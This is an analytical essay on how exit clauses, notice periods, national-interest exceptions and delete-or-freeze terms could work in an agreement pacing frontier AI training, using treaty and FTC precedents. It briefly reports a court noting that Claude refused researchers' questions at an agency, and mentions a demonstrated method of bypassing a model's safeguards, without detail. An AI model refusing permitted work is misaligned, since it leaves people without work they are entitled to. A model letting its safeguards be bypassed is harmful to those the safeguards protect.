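A party can spend the notice period preparing. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. Within days, it began building a missile-defence test site in Alaska, which the treaty had banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a historical summary. To start that soon, it must have done much of the planning before the treaty ended.

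Cedar would reduce the warning the others get if it prepared during the notice period. Suppose it needs two months to assemble chips and data for a training run above the cap, and three months for the run itself. If Cedar gives six months' notice and starts preparing only when the notice ends, Alder and Birch have 11 months before its new model is ready. If it assembles the chips and data during the notice period, they have nine months. If it also trains in secret for the last two months of notice, they have seven.

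Preparation is hard to ban because most of it looks like ordinary business. Cedar also needs chips to serve customers, and the small experiments that help it plan a large run may be legal under the cap. The ABM Treaty limited weapons, and each side also promised not to provide "a base" for a nationwide defence. A safety agreement could similarly forbid a developer from reserving computing power for a run above the cap. The auditor would then have to judge what each reservation was for, and Cedar would dispute the auditor's conclusions.

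A limit on total chips is easier to check, but it has to apply well before anyone gives notice, or Cedar could buy its chips in month 8 and give notice in month 9. Scher and colleagues would let their executive council limit annual AI chip production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave. They are stricter about sales of chipmaking equipment. Chips last only a few years, but a country that built its own chip industry as a member could keep producing them long after it left.

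Suspending an agreement lets a party avoid giving notice. When Russia suspended its participation in New START on 21 February 2023, it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, according to Wikiwand's *New START*. Such a promise is much less valuable if the other side can no longer inspect. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the three-month notice period never began.

A pacing agreement could treat a suspension of cooperation as notice of withdrawal. For example, if Cedar refused the auditor access for 30 days, its notice period could start automatically. But Cedar might welcome this if it wanted to leave, since the notice period would run while it hid what it held. To prevent that, days without access should not count towards the notice period, so Cedar would have to let the auditor back in before the agreement could release it.

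The Washington Naval Treaty expressly allowed a power to suspend most of its duties, but only during hostilities and after consultation with the others had failed to produce agreement. The power had to give the others notice, and two articles remained in force during the suspension. When the fighting ended, the powers had to meet and consider changing the treaty. An agreement among developers could similarly let a member suspend the cap in a defined emergency while keeping the auditor's access in force.

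A party can also give notice too late to be of any use. When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many states never accepted the withdrawal as valid. An agreement can address this argument with one sentence requiring a developer that withdraws its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

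It is harder to stop a developer from breaking the agreement before it gives notice. Cedar could start a forbidden run in month 7, give notice when the auditor becomes suspicious in month 9, and argue that the matter will soon be irrelevant. A notice period helps with this only if inspections can detect the run and the agreement lets the other parties pursue earlier violations after Cedar leaves.

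### What a company's period should be tied to

The treaty periods offer little guidance on how long a company's notice period should be, because companies move faster than states and have fewer ways to protect themselves from one another. Negotiators could base the period on training time, the gap between rivals or the time an audit takes.

Basing the notice period on training time would let the remaining developers match the one that leaves. If Alder needed five months to plan, train and test a larger model, and was allowed to start as soon as Cedar gave five months' notice, it would have the model ready on the day Cedar's notice ended. But the agreement exists to slow training, so it would be odd to choose a period because it gives everyone time to race. Training times also vary between models, and each developer knows its own far better than the auditor does.

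A notice period based on the gap between rivals fits the logic of deterrence better. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Three or four months' notice could therefore remove most of a typical lead if the others were free to catch up. Cedar's one-year lead is unusual and would require much longer notice. In an 18-month agreement, however, a developer with a 12-month notice period can leave early only if it gives notice in the first six months. Cedar finishes its model in month 9, too late to leave early. A developer that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

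The gap between rivals is hard to measure. The leading developer would have good reason to make it look small, and the companies already disagree about how to compare models. A fixed notice period, chosen before anyone knows who will be ahead, would avoid a dispute over the gap but would be too long or too short for some exits.

The time an audit takes seems the best basis for a minimum notice period, because an audit is a definite task that the auditor can time in a yearly rehearsal. But the auditor needs to be hired well before anyone gives notice. The companies that signed the White House accord had about three months to hire their auditors, so a developer with a three-month notice period could leave before a newly hired auditor had begun work.

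The agreement could therefore end a developer's duties after three months or when the auditor has finished the record, whichever is later. Cedar would then gain nothing by obstructing the audit. To protect Cedar from an auditor that never finishes, the agreement could release it after six months if it had given full access throughout. Both periods are guesses, and a first rehearsal might show that both are wrong.

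## National-interest exceptions

A national-interest exception lets a party leave an agreement, or stop following part of it, by claiming that important national interests are at stake. Arms-control treaties usually include one, called a supreme-interests clause. Negotiators used this clause in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and have reused it with few changes since. Scher and colleagues include it in their draft AI treaty, which lets a state withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

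On paper, this is a demanding test. Something extraordinary must have happened, so a new government cannot leave merely because it dislikes the treaty. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, so a banking crisis would not justify leaving a nuclear treaty. The state usually has to explain why it is leaving. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawing state must send a statement of the events to every other party and to the UN Security Council. The draft AI treaty requires only notice to its technical body.

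Under a national-interest exception, the state that wants to leave decides whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. This makes the clause easy to accept but hard to police. No government likes to let foreigners decide when its country is in danger. But if a state claims that a neighbour's chip purchases have jeopardized its supreme interests, the other parties can call this absurd, and the clause still gives nobody else the power to overrule it. Finke rates such a condition high for preserving sovereignty, but low for tracking the real level of risk and for verifiability.

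The requirement that events justifying withdrawal relate to the treaty's subject would be an especially weak limit in an AI agreement. Almost any technical advance abroad is related to AI, and AI developers announce advances every week.

International trade law has a similar exception that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in an emergency. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, but it left Russia, which had invoked the exception, considerable freedom to decide what was necessary. In 2022, another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States refused to accept the ruling. An outside panel can therefore review such claims if the text allows it, but a powerful state may ignore the result.

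The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons restricts exit further. According to Finke, a state that is party to an armed conflict cannot withdraw until the conflict ends. This prevents exit when a state is most likely to want it, and may be one reason no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 rested on the idea that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would start a nuclear war if it could not defend itself against retaliation. It allowed each country two small missile-defence sites, and they later reduced the limit to one each.

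President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty hindered the United States in developing defences against future missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. In the formal notice to Russia, the United States added that several states were developing long-range missiles and that some groups had shown they were willing to attack it.

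These events related to the treaty's subject, but they probably did not cause the decision. Bush had campaigned for missile defence in 2000, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and other countries' missile programmes had been growing for years. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Nobody ruled on whether the reasons were good enough.

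The exit took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never entered into force. In December, Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile-defence system. The military installed the first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017.

The United States had developed much of the necessary know-how while the treaty was in force. The treaty restricted deployment and some kinds of testing but allowed tests of ground-based interceptors, and a prototype hit its target in 1999. Russia had not supplied this technology and had no obvious claim to it.

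### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, while it was building a small reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor started up in 1986, and North Korea later built a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. It did not accept full inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites.

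On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing a US–South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's alleged bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a deal the following year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two promised power reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

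The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium-enrichment programme. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice, counting the days of notice it had already served in 1993. According to Finke, it cited hostile US policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. North Korea then separated the plutonium in the stored rods, enough for several bombs.

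Governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. One objection is that its old notice had lapsed, so it had to give three months' notice again, but that would only have postponed its exit until April 2003. A stronger objection is that leaving a treaty should not free a state from responsibility for having broken it. The treaty has no body that can decide such disputes. At a 2003 meeting of the parties, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that they would not have to settle whether it was still a member.

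North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state after it has left, though they acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the programme. However, the Security Council's power comes from the UN Charter and does not depend on whether a state ever joined the treaty.

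### How much came from membership

North Korea made much of its progress towards a bomb while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but membership doesn't seem to have provided much of the technology. It had received a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Soviet institutes had trained its scientists. It based the Yongbyon reactor on a publicly available British design and began building it before joining the treaty. The Soviet Union had promised it power reactors if it joined, but never delivered them.

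Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more to give North Korea time than to slow its weapons program. For several years it could build at Yongbyon as a member in good standing, without full inspections. The 1994 deal later gave it fuel oil while it kept its spent fuel rods. But inspections exposed its false declaration, and the freeze under the 1994 deal stopped it from using the rods for eight years, so it might have had a bomb sooner if it had never joined.

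The comparison with Cedar is therefore only partial. Cedar also built its month-9 model mostly by itself, but it used Alder's warning about a failed training run. Unlike North Korea, Cedar followed the rules. The case for taking away North Korea's plutonium rested on its breach of the rules and on the danger, neither of which depends on who contributed the technology.

North Korea also took almost four years to test a nuclear weapon after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A developer that leaves an agreement with a finished model can use it the same day, so a ruling on whether its reasons for leaving were valid would have to come much sooner to be useful.

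### Who could invoke the exception for a company

A company has no "supreme interests" as these treaties use the term. If Cedar went bankrupt, its shareholders would suffer, but the country might be just as safe. A national-interest exception in an agreement among companies therefore has to specify who can invoke it on the nation's behalf.

If Cedar could invoke the exception itself, it would have the strongest incentive to exaggerate a threat and the least authority to judge it. Cedar could then leave almost at will, as long as it first announced that leaving was in the national interest.

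Cedar's government has a better claim to decide whether an exception applies. It has intelligence on foreign developers, and voters can hold it responsible for national security. But it may want Cedar to win for commercial reasons, or want the capability for its own use. The developers may also come from different countries. If Alder and Cedar are American and Birch is British, the US government could release Cedar from the agreement on grounds that the British government considers false, and Birch would lose ground to Cedar while keeping its promise.

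A neutral panel would have the least to gain, but it would lack classified information and might take months to reach a decision. To get around this, the panel could decide factual matters, such as whether an outside developer has trained a model above the cap, and the government could then decide whether this threatens the country. Cedar could ask the panel and the government to act but could not invoke the exception on its own. A government might accept this arrangement more readily than a panel that ruled on its security interests, judging by the American reaction to the tariff ruling.

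### A foreign rival catches up

This trigger is the closest to the treaty clause. Suppose a Chinese developer outside the agreement releases a model that scores 138 on the invented capability index, while Cedar's month-9 model scores 140. Cedar says the country is about to lose its lead. Alder replies that the Chinese developer trained its model on answers from Cedar's models and could not have got that far alone.

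ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for the ways Chinese developers benefit from following American ones. They can train on American models' outputs, buy specialised training data once it gets cheaper, or copy proven techniques. The article estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If the rival caught up by drafting, a stronger model from Cedar would restore the lead for a while and then give the rival something better to copy. Making Cedar's model harder to copy might serve the national interest better than releasing Cedar from the cap.

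Model scores are therefore a poor trigger, and Cedar could also make its lead look smaller by withholding its best model. Chips would be easier to verify. In Finke's scenario, the danger begins when an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. But the cap must be higher than what outsiders can already train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what their draft would allow. If three Western companies adopted that cap, the trigger would already have been met when they signed.

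### The argument over China

The Trump administration opposes slowing down mainly because of China. Trump says that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). According to Sanger, the administration argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks a slowdown would let adversaries without the same qualms catch up, and that an international agreement would probably never happen.

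Some evidence supports this pessimism. Sanger notes that the Biden White House needed about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced only a plan for experts to talk. People who favour caution share part of the worry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, for example, treats unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes as one of the main ways restraint could do harm.

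Leading developers accept much of this argument but disagree about what follows from it. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that lead. He argues that coordinated pacing within that limit would give developers time for safety work without giving up the lead.

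*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the United States could slow frontier AI development without falling behind China. Parrack argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that a leading US company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the US company could slow to about 53% of its full speed and still match its rival. It could use the spare computing power for safety and security, including protecting its models from theft, without which its lead may be worth little.

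He adds that the United States could deploy far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units against 0.5). If four US companies each spent that amount, the ratio would fall to 14.

The main question is how much time pacing could add for safety work. If US developers had a seven-month lead and worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would be gone after 14 months. US developers would have made seven months' progress in that time, so they would have gained seven months for safety work, the same as their original lead. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, so the lead alone would not provide enough time.

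Pacing could gain more time if Chinese progress slowed as well. If Chinese developers dropped to three-quarters speed because they had less to copy, the same lead would last 28 months and provide 14 extra months. ChinaTalk argues that something like this would happen, and concludes that limits on computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack's estimate is consistent with this. If Chinese companies really do research at about half the speed, their lag should keep growing unless they make up the difference by copying the leaders.

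These are estimates from historical trends, and nobody has tested them by slowing down. They also depend on government policy. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power or if export controls on chips failed, and Alder, Birch and Cedar could not prevent either. The developers' case for moderate pacing seems stronger than the administration's case against any slowdown, but it does not justify a unilateral stop of a year or more. According to Berkowitz, even Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

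### A domestic rival ignores the agreement

Suppose Alder, which is also American, trains a model above the cap and denies it. Cedar's commercial position gets worse, but the United States has not lost its lead over any other country. Alder's breach may give Cedar a good reason to stop complying, but that reason has little to do with the national interest.

The party that breaches a treaty is sometimes also the foreign threat, so it can make sense to cite the breach as a national-interest reason to leave. The United States did this in 2019, when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and cited Russian non-compliance as the extraordinary event. But Alder is not foreign, and Cedar's government can investigate it or pass a law.

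An ordinary remedy for breach would fit better than the national-interest exception. The auditor could confirm the violation, and the agreement could then let Birch and Cedar suspend the cap until Alder complied. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers a similar situation but lets OpenAI judge it. Handling a breach separately would also stop Cedar from bypassing the auditor by calling a commercial dispute a security emergency.

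### A government demands a capability

The closest real case is the early-2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

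Anthropic refused in February 2026 to remove its limits. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred its products from the Defense Department's supply chain under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Both laws deal with suppliers that pose a security risk, so contractors also could not use Claude in their work for the department.

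In August, a federal court in California struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation defines risk more broadly, and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent.

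The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and interpreted ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court attributed the order to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term, not its public advocacy.

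Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

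The dispute concerned how a customer could use existing models, so it is only indirectly relevant to a cap on training. The department did not force Anthropic to supply anything, but it made refusal expensive. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed that figure. If Cedar expected similar treatment for refusing to train a military model above the cap, it would gain less from staying in the agreement. The ruling also suggests that US courts might defer heavily to a government that invoked a national-interest exception, so the agreement could not rely on them to reject weak justifications.

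The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of $10,000 and a year in prison. Anthropic said that, during the February negotiations, the Pentagon threatened to use the act. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

Courts have not settled whether the act could make an AI developer remove its limits or train a new model. Under the main regulations, a supplier can generally refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and Cedar could argue that it does not sell models above the cap. The government could reply that Anthropic's limits are policy restrictions, or that Cedar already sells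 training services.

The act also protects companies from liability for damages caused by complying with an order. In 1976, a US appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft manufacturer that had delivered airliners late because it gave priority to military work during the Vietnam War. If Cedar breached the agreement by complying with a government order for a model, Alder and Birch probably could not recover damages, whatever the agreement said about exceptions.

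That protection could tempt Cedar to ask for an order. Its executives might tell defence officials that only a larger model would meet their needs, receive the order and sell a version of the model to banks a year later. An exception for government demands should therefore cover only the model ordered and its use by the government, though Cedar's staff would still learn from building it. The exception should also require the order to be in writing and shown to the auditor.

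### Whether an agreement needs the exception

Finke would include a supreme-interests clause only because he assumes a capable country is outside the agreement. Otherwise, he would leave it out, citing the controversial withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty.

The naval treaty is weak support for this because it had no supreme-interests clause. Any party could leave without giving reasons, and the treaty ended after Japan did so. Finke's main reasoning is more convincing. If every capable country has joined, a member that leaves usually creates the danger it claims to fear. If a capable country stays outside, members may need to respond to a threat that the agreement cannot control.

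Companies will nearly always face a capable outsider, whether a Chinese developer or a domestic one that never signed. Finke's reasoning therefore implies that their agreement should have some exception, but this could be a temporary increase in the cap rather than a right to leave. If the panel confirmed that an outsider had passed the cap and the governments concerned agreed that this was dangerous, the agreement could raise the cap for all three developers by just enough to keep them ahead. Testing and audits would continue, and the higher cap would lapse after six months unless the governments renewed it. Cedar could then respond to the Chinese model while still bound by its other duties, though it would keep whatever it had trained under the higher cap.

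## Exit clauses that return, delete or freeze what was built

Notice periods and national-interest exceptions affect when Cedar can leave the pacing agreement and what reasons it must give. They do not limit what it does with its month-9 model afterwards. Four kinds of exit term could:

- A return term makes Cedar give back what the other developers supplied.
- A continuing duty makes Cedar keep testing a model and reporting incidents after it has left.
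- A deletion term makes Cedar destroy a model.
- A freeze lets Cedar run a model but forbids it to train the model further, or to build a successor with it, for a set time.

AI developers' existing safety agreements do not appear to require a developer that leaves to return, delete or freeze what it built. Precedents for such terms come from nuclear trade, commercial contracts and consumer protection.

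### Returning material and equipment

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. The United States had supplied heavy water for the same reactor, and in 1978 Congress tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires most nuclear trade agreements to give the United States a right to demand the return of materials and equipment the partner received, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium it produced with them. The United States can use this right if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends an agreement that provides for IAEA safeguards, the inspections and records that show whether nuclear material is still in peaceful use. Agreements with countries that already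 have nuclear weapons don't need this term, and the president can exempt other agreements.

In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council encouraged all nuclear suppliers to adopt a similar right (United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). Under the resolution, a supplier could also demand its goods back if the IAEA's board found that the recipient had broken its safeguards agreement, even if the recipient had not tried to leave. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, but the resolution only "encourages" suppliers to require this right, so a recipient has to return goods only if it agreed to do so when it bought them.

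Inspectors can check a return fairly well, because they keep accounts of nuclear material and a reactor is hard to hide. Getting the goods back is harder, because a reactor that has run for years is radioactive and the supplier cannot remove it without the recipient's help. The supplier can stop selling fuel, but that matters less to a country that can make its own. Returns can also be expensive. Under the 2007 nuclear trade agreement between the United States and India, a country that takes items back must pay the other the items' fair market value and the cost of removal.

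An exit clause could require Cedar to return chips that Alder had lent it, or Birch's incident reports, when it left the agreement. The auditor would check the returned items against a log of what each developer had sent. If Cedar had trained a model on Alder's chips, the model would be the closest equivalent of plutonium produced in a supplied reactor. Unlike a country returning plutonium, though, Cedar could send Alder the model weights and still have a copy.

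### Why know-how cannot go back

Know-how is even harder to return than weights, because Cedar's engineers would still remember what they had learned from the others.

The return right in Section 123 covers only materials, equipment and what the partner produced with them, not know-how. The partner must instead promise not to use "sensitive nuclear technology" for weapons, and any nuclear plant it builds with that technology must meet the section's requirements. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* describes Resolution 1887's return right as extending to plutonium or enriched uranium made with imported "technology", but the resolution itself mentions only material and equipment.

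An AI agreement could similarly attach duties to any model that Cedar builds with Alder's methods. An inspector can often recognise the design of an enrichment plant, but an auditor can rarely tell from a finished model which training methods its developer used. To apply the rule, the auditor would therefore need to see Cedar's code and training records after Cedar leaves.

Governments have sometimes dealt with know-how by keeping track of the people who have it. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Their draft treaty would let officials interview AI researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A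 government could monitor that many people, but Alder has no right to monitor Cedar's employees, though it could offer them better jobs.

### Duties that outlast membership

Commercial contracts often contain a survival clause, which keeps named duties in force after the contract ends. The usual example is a duty of confidentiality, which commonly lasts several more years. Without such a clause, ending a contract generally releases the parties from future duties, though they can still sue over earlier breaches.

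Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text known as INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country but remains in force only while the country belongs to the treaty, so a country that leaves the treaty also ends the inspections.

An older type of agreement, based on INFCIRC/66, covers particular items such as one reactor and its fuel. Since the 1970s, these agreements have generally kept safeguards in place for as long as the items, or material made with them, could still be useful for nuclear purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, have such agreements. They cover far less than a comprehensive agreement, but a country cannot end them by leaving a treaty.

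Section 123 requires the more durable arrangement for American exports. The partner must guarantee safeguards on supplied items for as long as it controls them, even if the trade agreement ends "for any reason". Resolution 1887 "urges" suppliers to require the same, which is slightly stronger than the "encourages" it uses for the return right. The wording may be stronger because continued inspections burden a recipient much less than giving up a reactor.

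AI developers' pledges are closer to the comprehensive safeguards agreements, since a company that leaves usually drops all its duties at once. A pacing agreement could attach some duties to each model that a developer trains under it. Cedar's survival clause might work as follows:

- The clause takes effect on exit and covers the month-9 model and any model that Cedar derives from it.
- Cedar tests these models for dangerous capabilities after every substantial update.
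- It reports serious incidents to the auditor within 72 hours, and the auditor passes on warnings that the other developers need.
- The duties end when Cedar stops running the models, or after three years if that comes first.

The auditor could check the test results by running the same tests through the interface that customers use. Incident reports are harder to check because Cedar would have most of the evidence. The auditor could compare them with public complaints and with reports to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and Cedar would have this duty even if it left the agreement.

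The word "derives" could cause disputes. Cedar might rename the model, train it for another month and claim it was a different model. The clause should therefore cover any model that starts from the old weights or trains on the old model's answers. Enforcement is also difficult. If Cedar stopped sending reports, Alder would struggle to show how much money it had lost, and courts are often reluctant to supervise a continuing duty between hostile companies.

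A country can also leave an agreement to escape the consequences of an earlier breach. Resolution 1887 affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cedar's agreement should include the same rule and give the auditor the right to finish investigations that began before exit. Such terms have limits. North Korea had an item-specific safeguards agreement for its Soviet-supplied research reactor, but that made little difference once it had expelled the inspectors.

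Continuing duties would probably be the easiest exit term to negotiate because they place little burden on Cedar. They would also do little to deter Cedar from leaving, since it could still use and improve its model.

### Orders to delete a model

According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data before it reached a settlement with Everalbum that required the same. Deleting only the data would have let a company keep much of what it had gained from them.

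| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | The photos, and models or algorithms it had built with users' facial data | A sworn statement that it had deleted the models |
| WW International (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models or algorithms it had built with them | A $1.5 million penalty |
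| Rite Aid (2023) | Its facial-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and models or algorithms built with them | A five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, and a duty to tell others to delete what they had received |

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) points out that deletion changed the deterrent for companies from a fairly small fine to the possible loss of an important business asset.

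The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. The risk of prosecution gives the signer a good reason to tell the truth, but the statement is not technical proof that no copy remains. Such proof is hardly possible when anyone with access could have copied the files. The order to Rite Aid also had to address copies outside the company.

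Deletion also did not remove Everalbum's know-how. The company had changed its name to Paravision and moved into selling facial recognition to other businesses. It said it had released a new model before the settlement, without using data from the app's users. If so, the order removed its older models but not its ability to make new ones.

Cedar could rebuild a deleted model too, and the longer it waited, the less computing power it would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, if Cedar deleted its month-9 model at the end of month 12, it could then train an equally good one with about 76% of the original computation. A year after the original training, it would need a third. These figures don't account for what its engineers learned the first time.

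Cedar might offer to remove only what a model had learned from Birch's reports through unlearning, which means adjusting a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) explains why a single test cannot confirm that unlearning has worked. A model may show no trace of a record because the developer either removed it carefully or damaged the whole model.

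To tell these apart, an auditor may need copies of the model from before and after the removal. Owners and regulators may have both, but an ordinary customer does not. An auditor that kept the earlier copy as evidence would also be keeping the model that Cedar was supposed to have changed.

The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March, Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador had described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which two dating-app companies agreed to stop data practices that the agency considered deceptive.

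The FTC has also set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. In its announcements, the FTC linked that decision to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the FTC found no valid legal violation in its original complaint and thought the order would unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr decision did not concern model deletion, but together with Meador's remarks it suggests that the current FTC is unlikely to order deletion often.

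All of these orders followed alleged wrongdoing, so they are a poor precedent for deleting the month-9 model, which Cedar trained within the cap on its own chips. A better trigger for deletion would be a breach, such as a secret training run above the cap, or a finding that a model was dangerous and Cedar could not make it safe. The agreement could then require Cedar to delete every copy, swear that it had done so and give the auditor access to its storage systems. Cedar could still hide a copy, but any employee who knew about it could expose the company.

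### Freezing a model

A freeze would let Cedar's customers keep using the month-9 model while limiting how much Cedar gained from leaving early. A hospital with a three-year contract, for example, would not lose the model because of a dispute between developers.

Section 123 has a similar rule for nuclear fuel. A country can burn American-supplied fuel in a reactor, but it generally needs US approval to reprocess or enrich the fuel or otherwise alter its "form or content". Reprocessing is the sensitive step because it separates plutonium. For an AI model, the sensitive steps are training it further and using it to build a better one.

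Cedar's exit would trigger a freeze on its model, which could last until month 18, when Alder and Birch would also be free of the agreement. Cedar would keep selling access to the model but would not change its weights. The auditor would record a fingerprint of the weight files at exit and later compare it with the files on Cedar's servers. Fingerprints work well here because the permitted files should not change at all. The auditor would still need access to the servers, and Cedar might run an altered copy elsewhere.

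The freeze should allow safety repairs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a classifier (a model that screens requests or answers) to block that method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

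Anthropic could stop the models quickly, but it had to train something new before it could fully restore them. A complete ban on training could therefore leave Cedar running a model with a known weakness. The freeze could let Cedar add filters freely but change the model itself only for repairs that the auditor approves and tests for new capabilities.

The agreement also needs to specify when the freeze ends. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system could resume. Negotiators would therefore have few examples to copy when writing the conditions for ending a freeze. A fixed date would be simpler than a test of whether the danger had passed.

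Cedar could get around a narrow freeze through distillation, by training a new model to imitate the frozen one's answers. The frozen model's weights would not change, so its fingerprint would still match. Cedar might not even need to query the frozen model, because it would already have the answers the model had given to customers.

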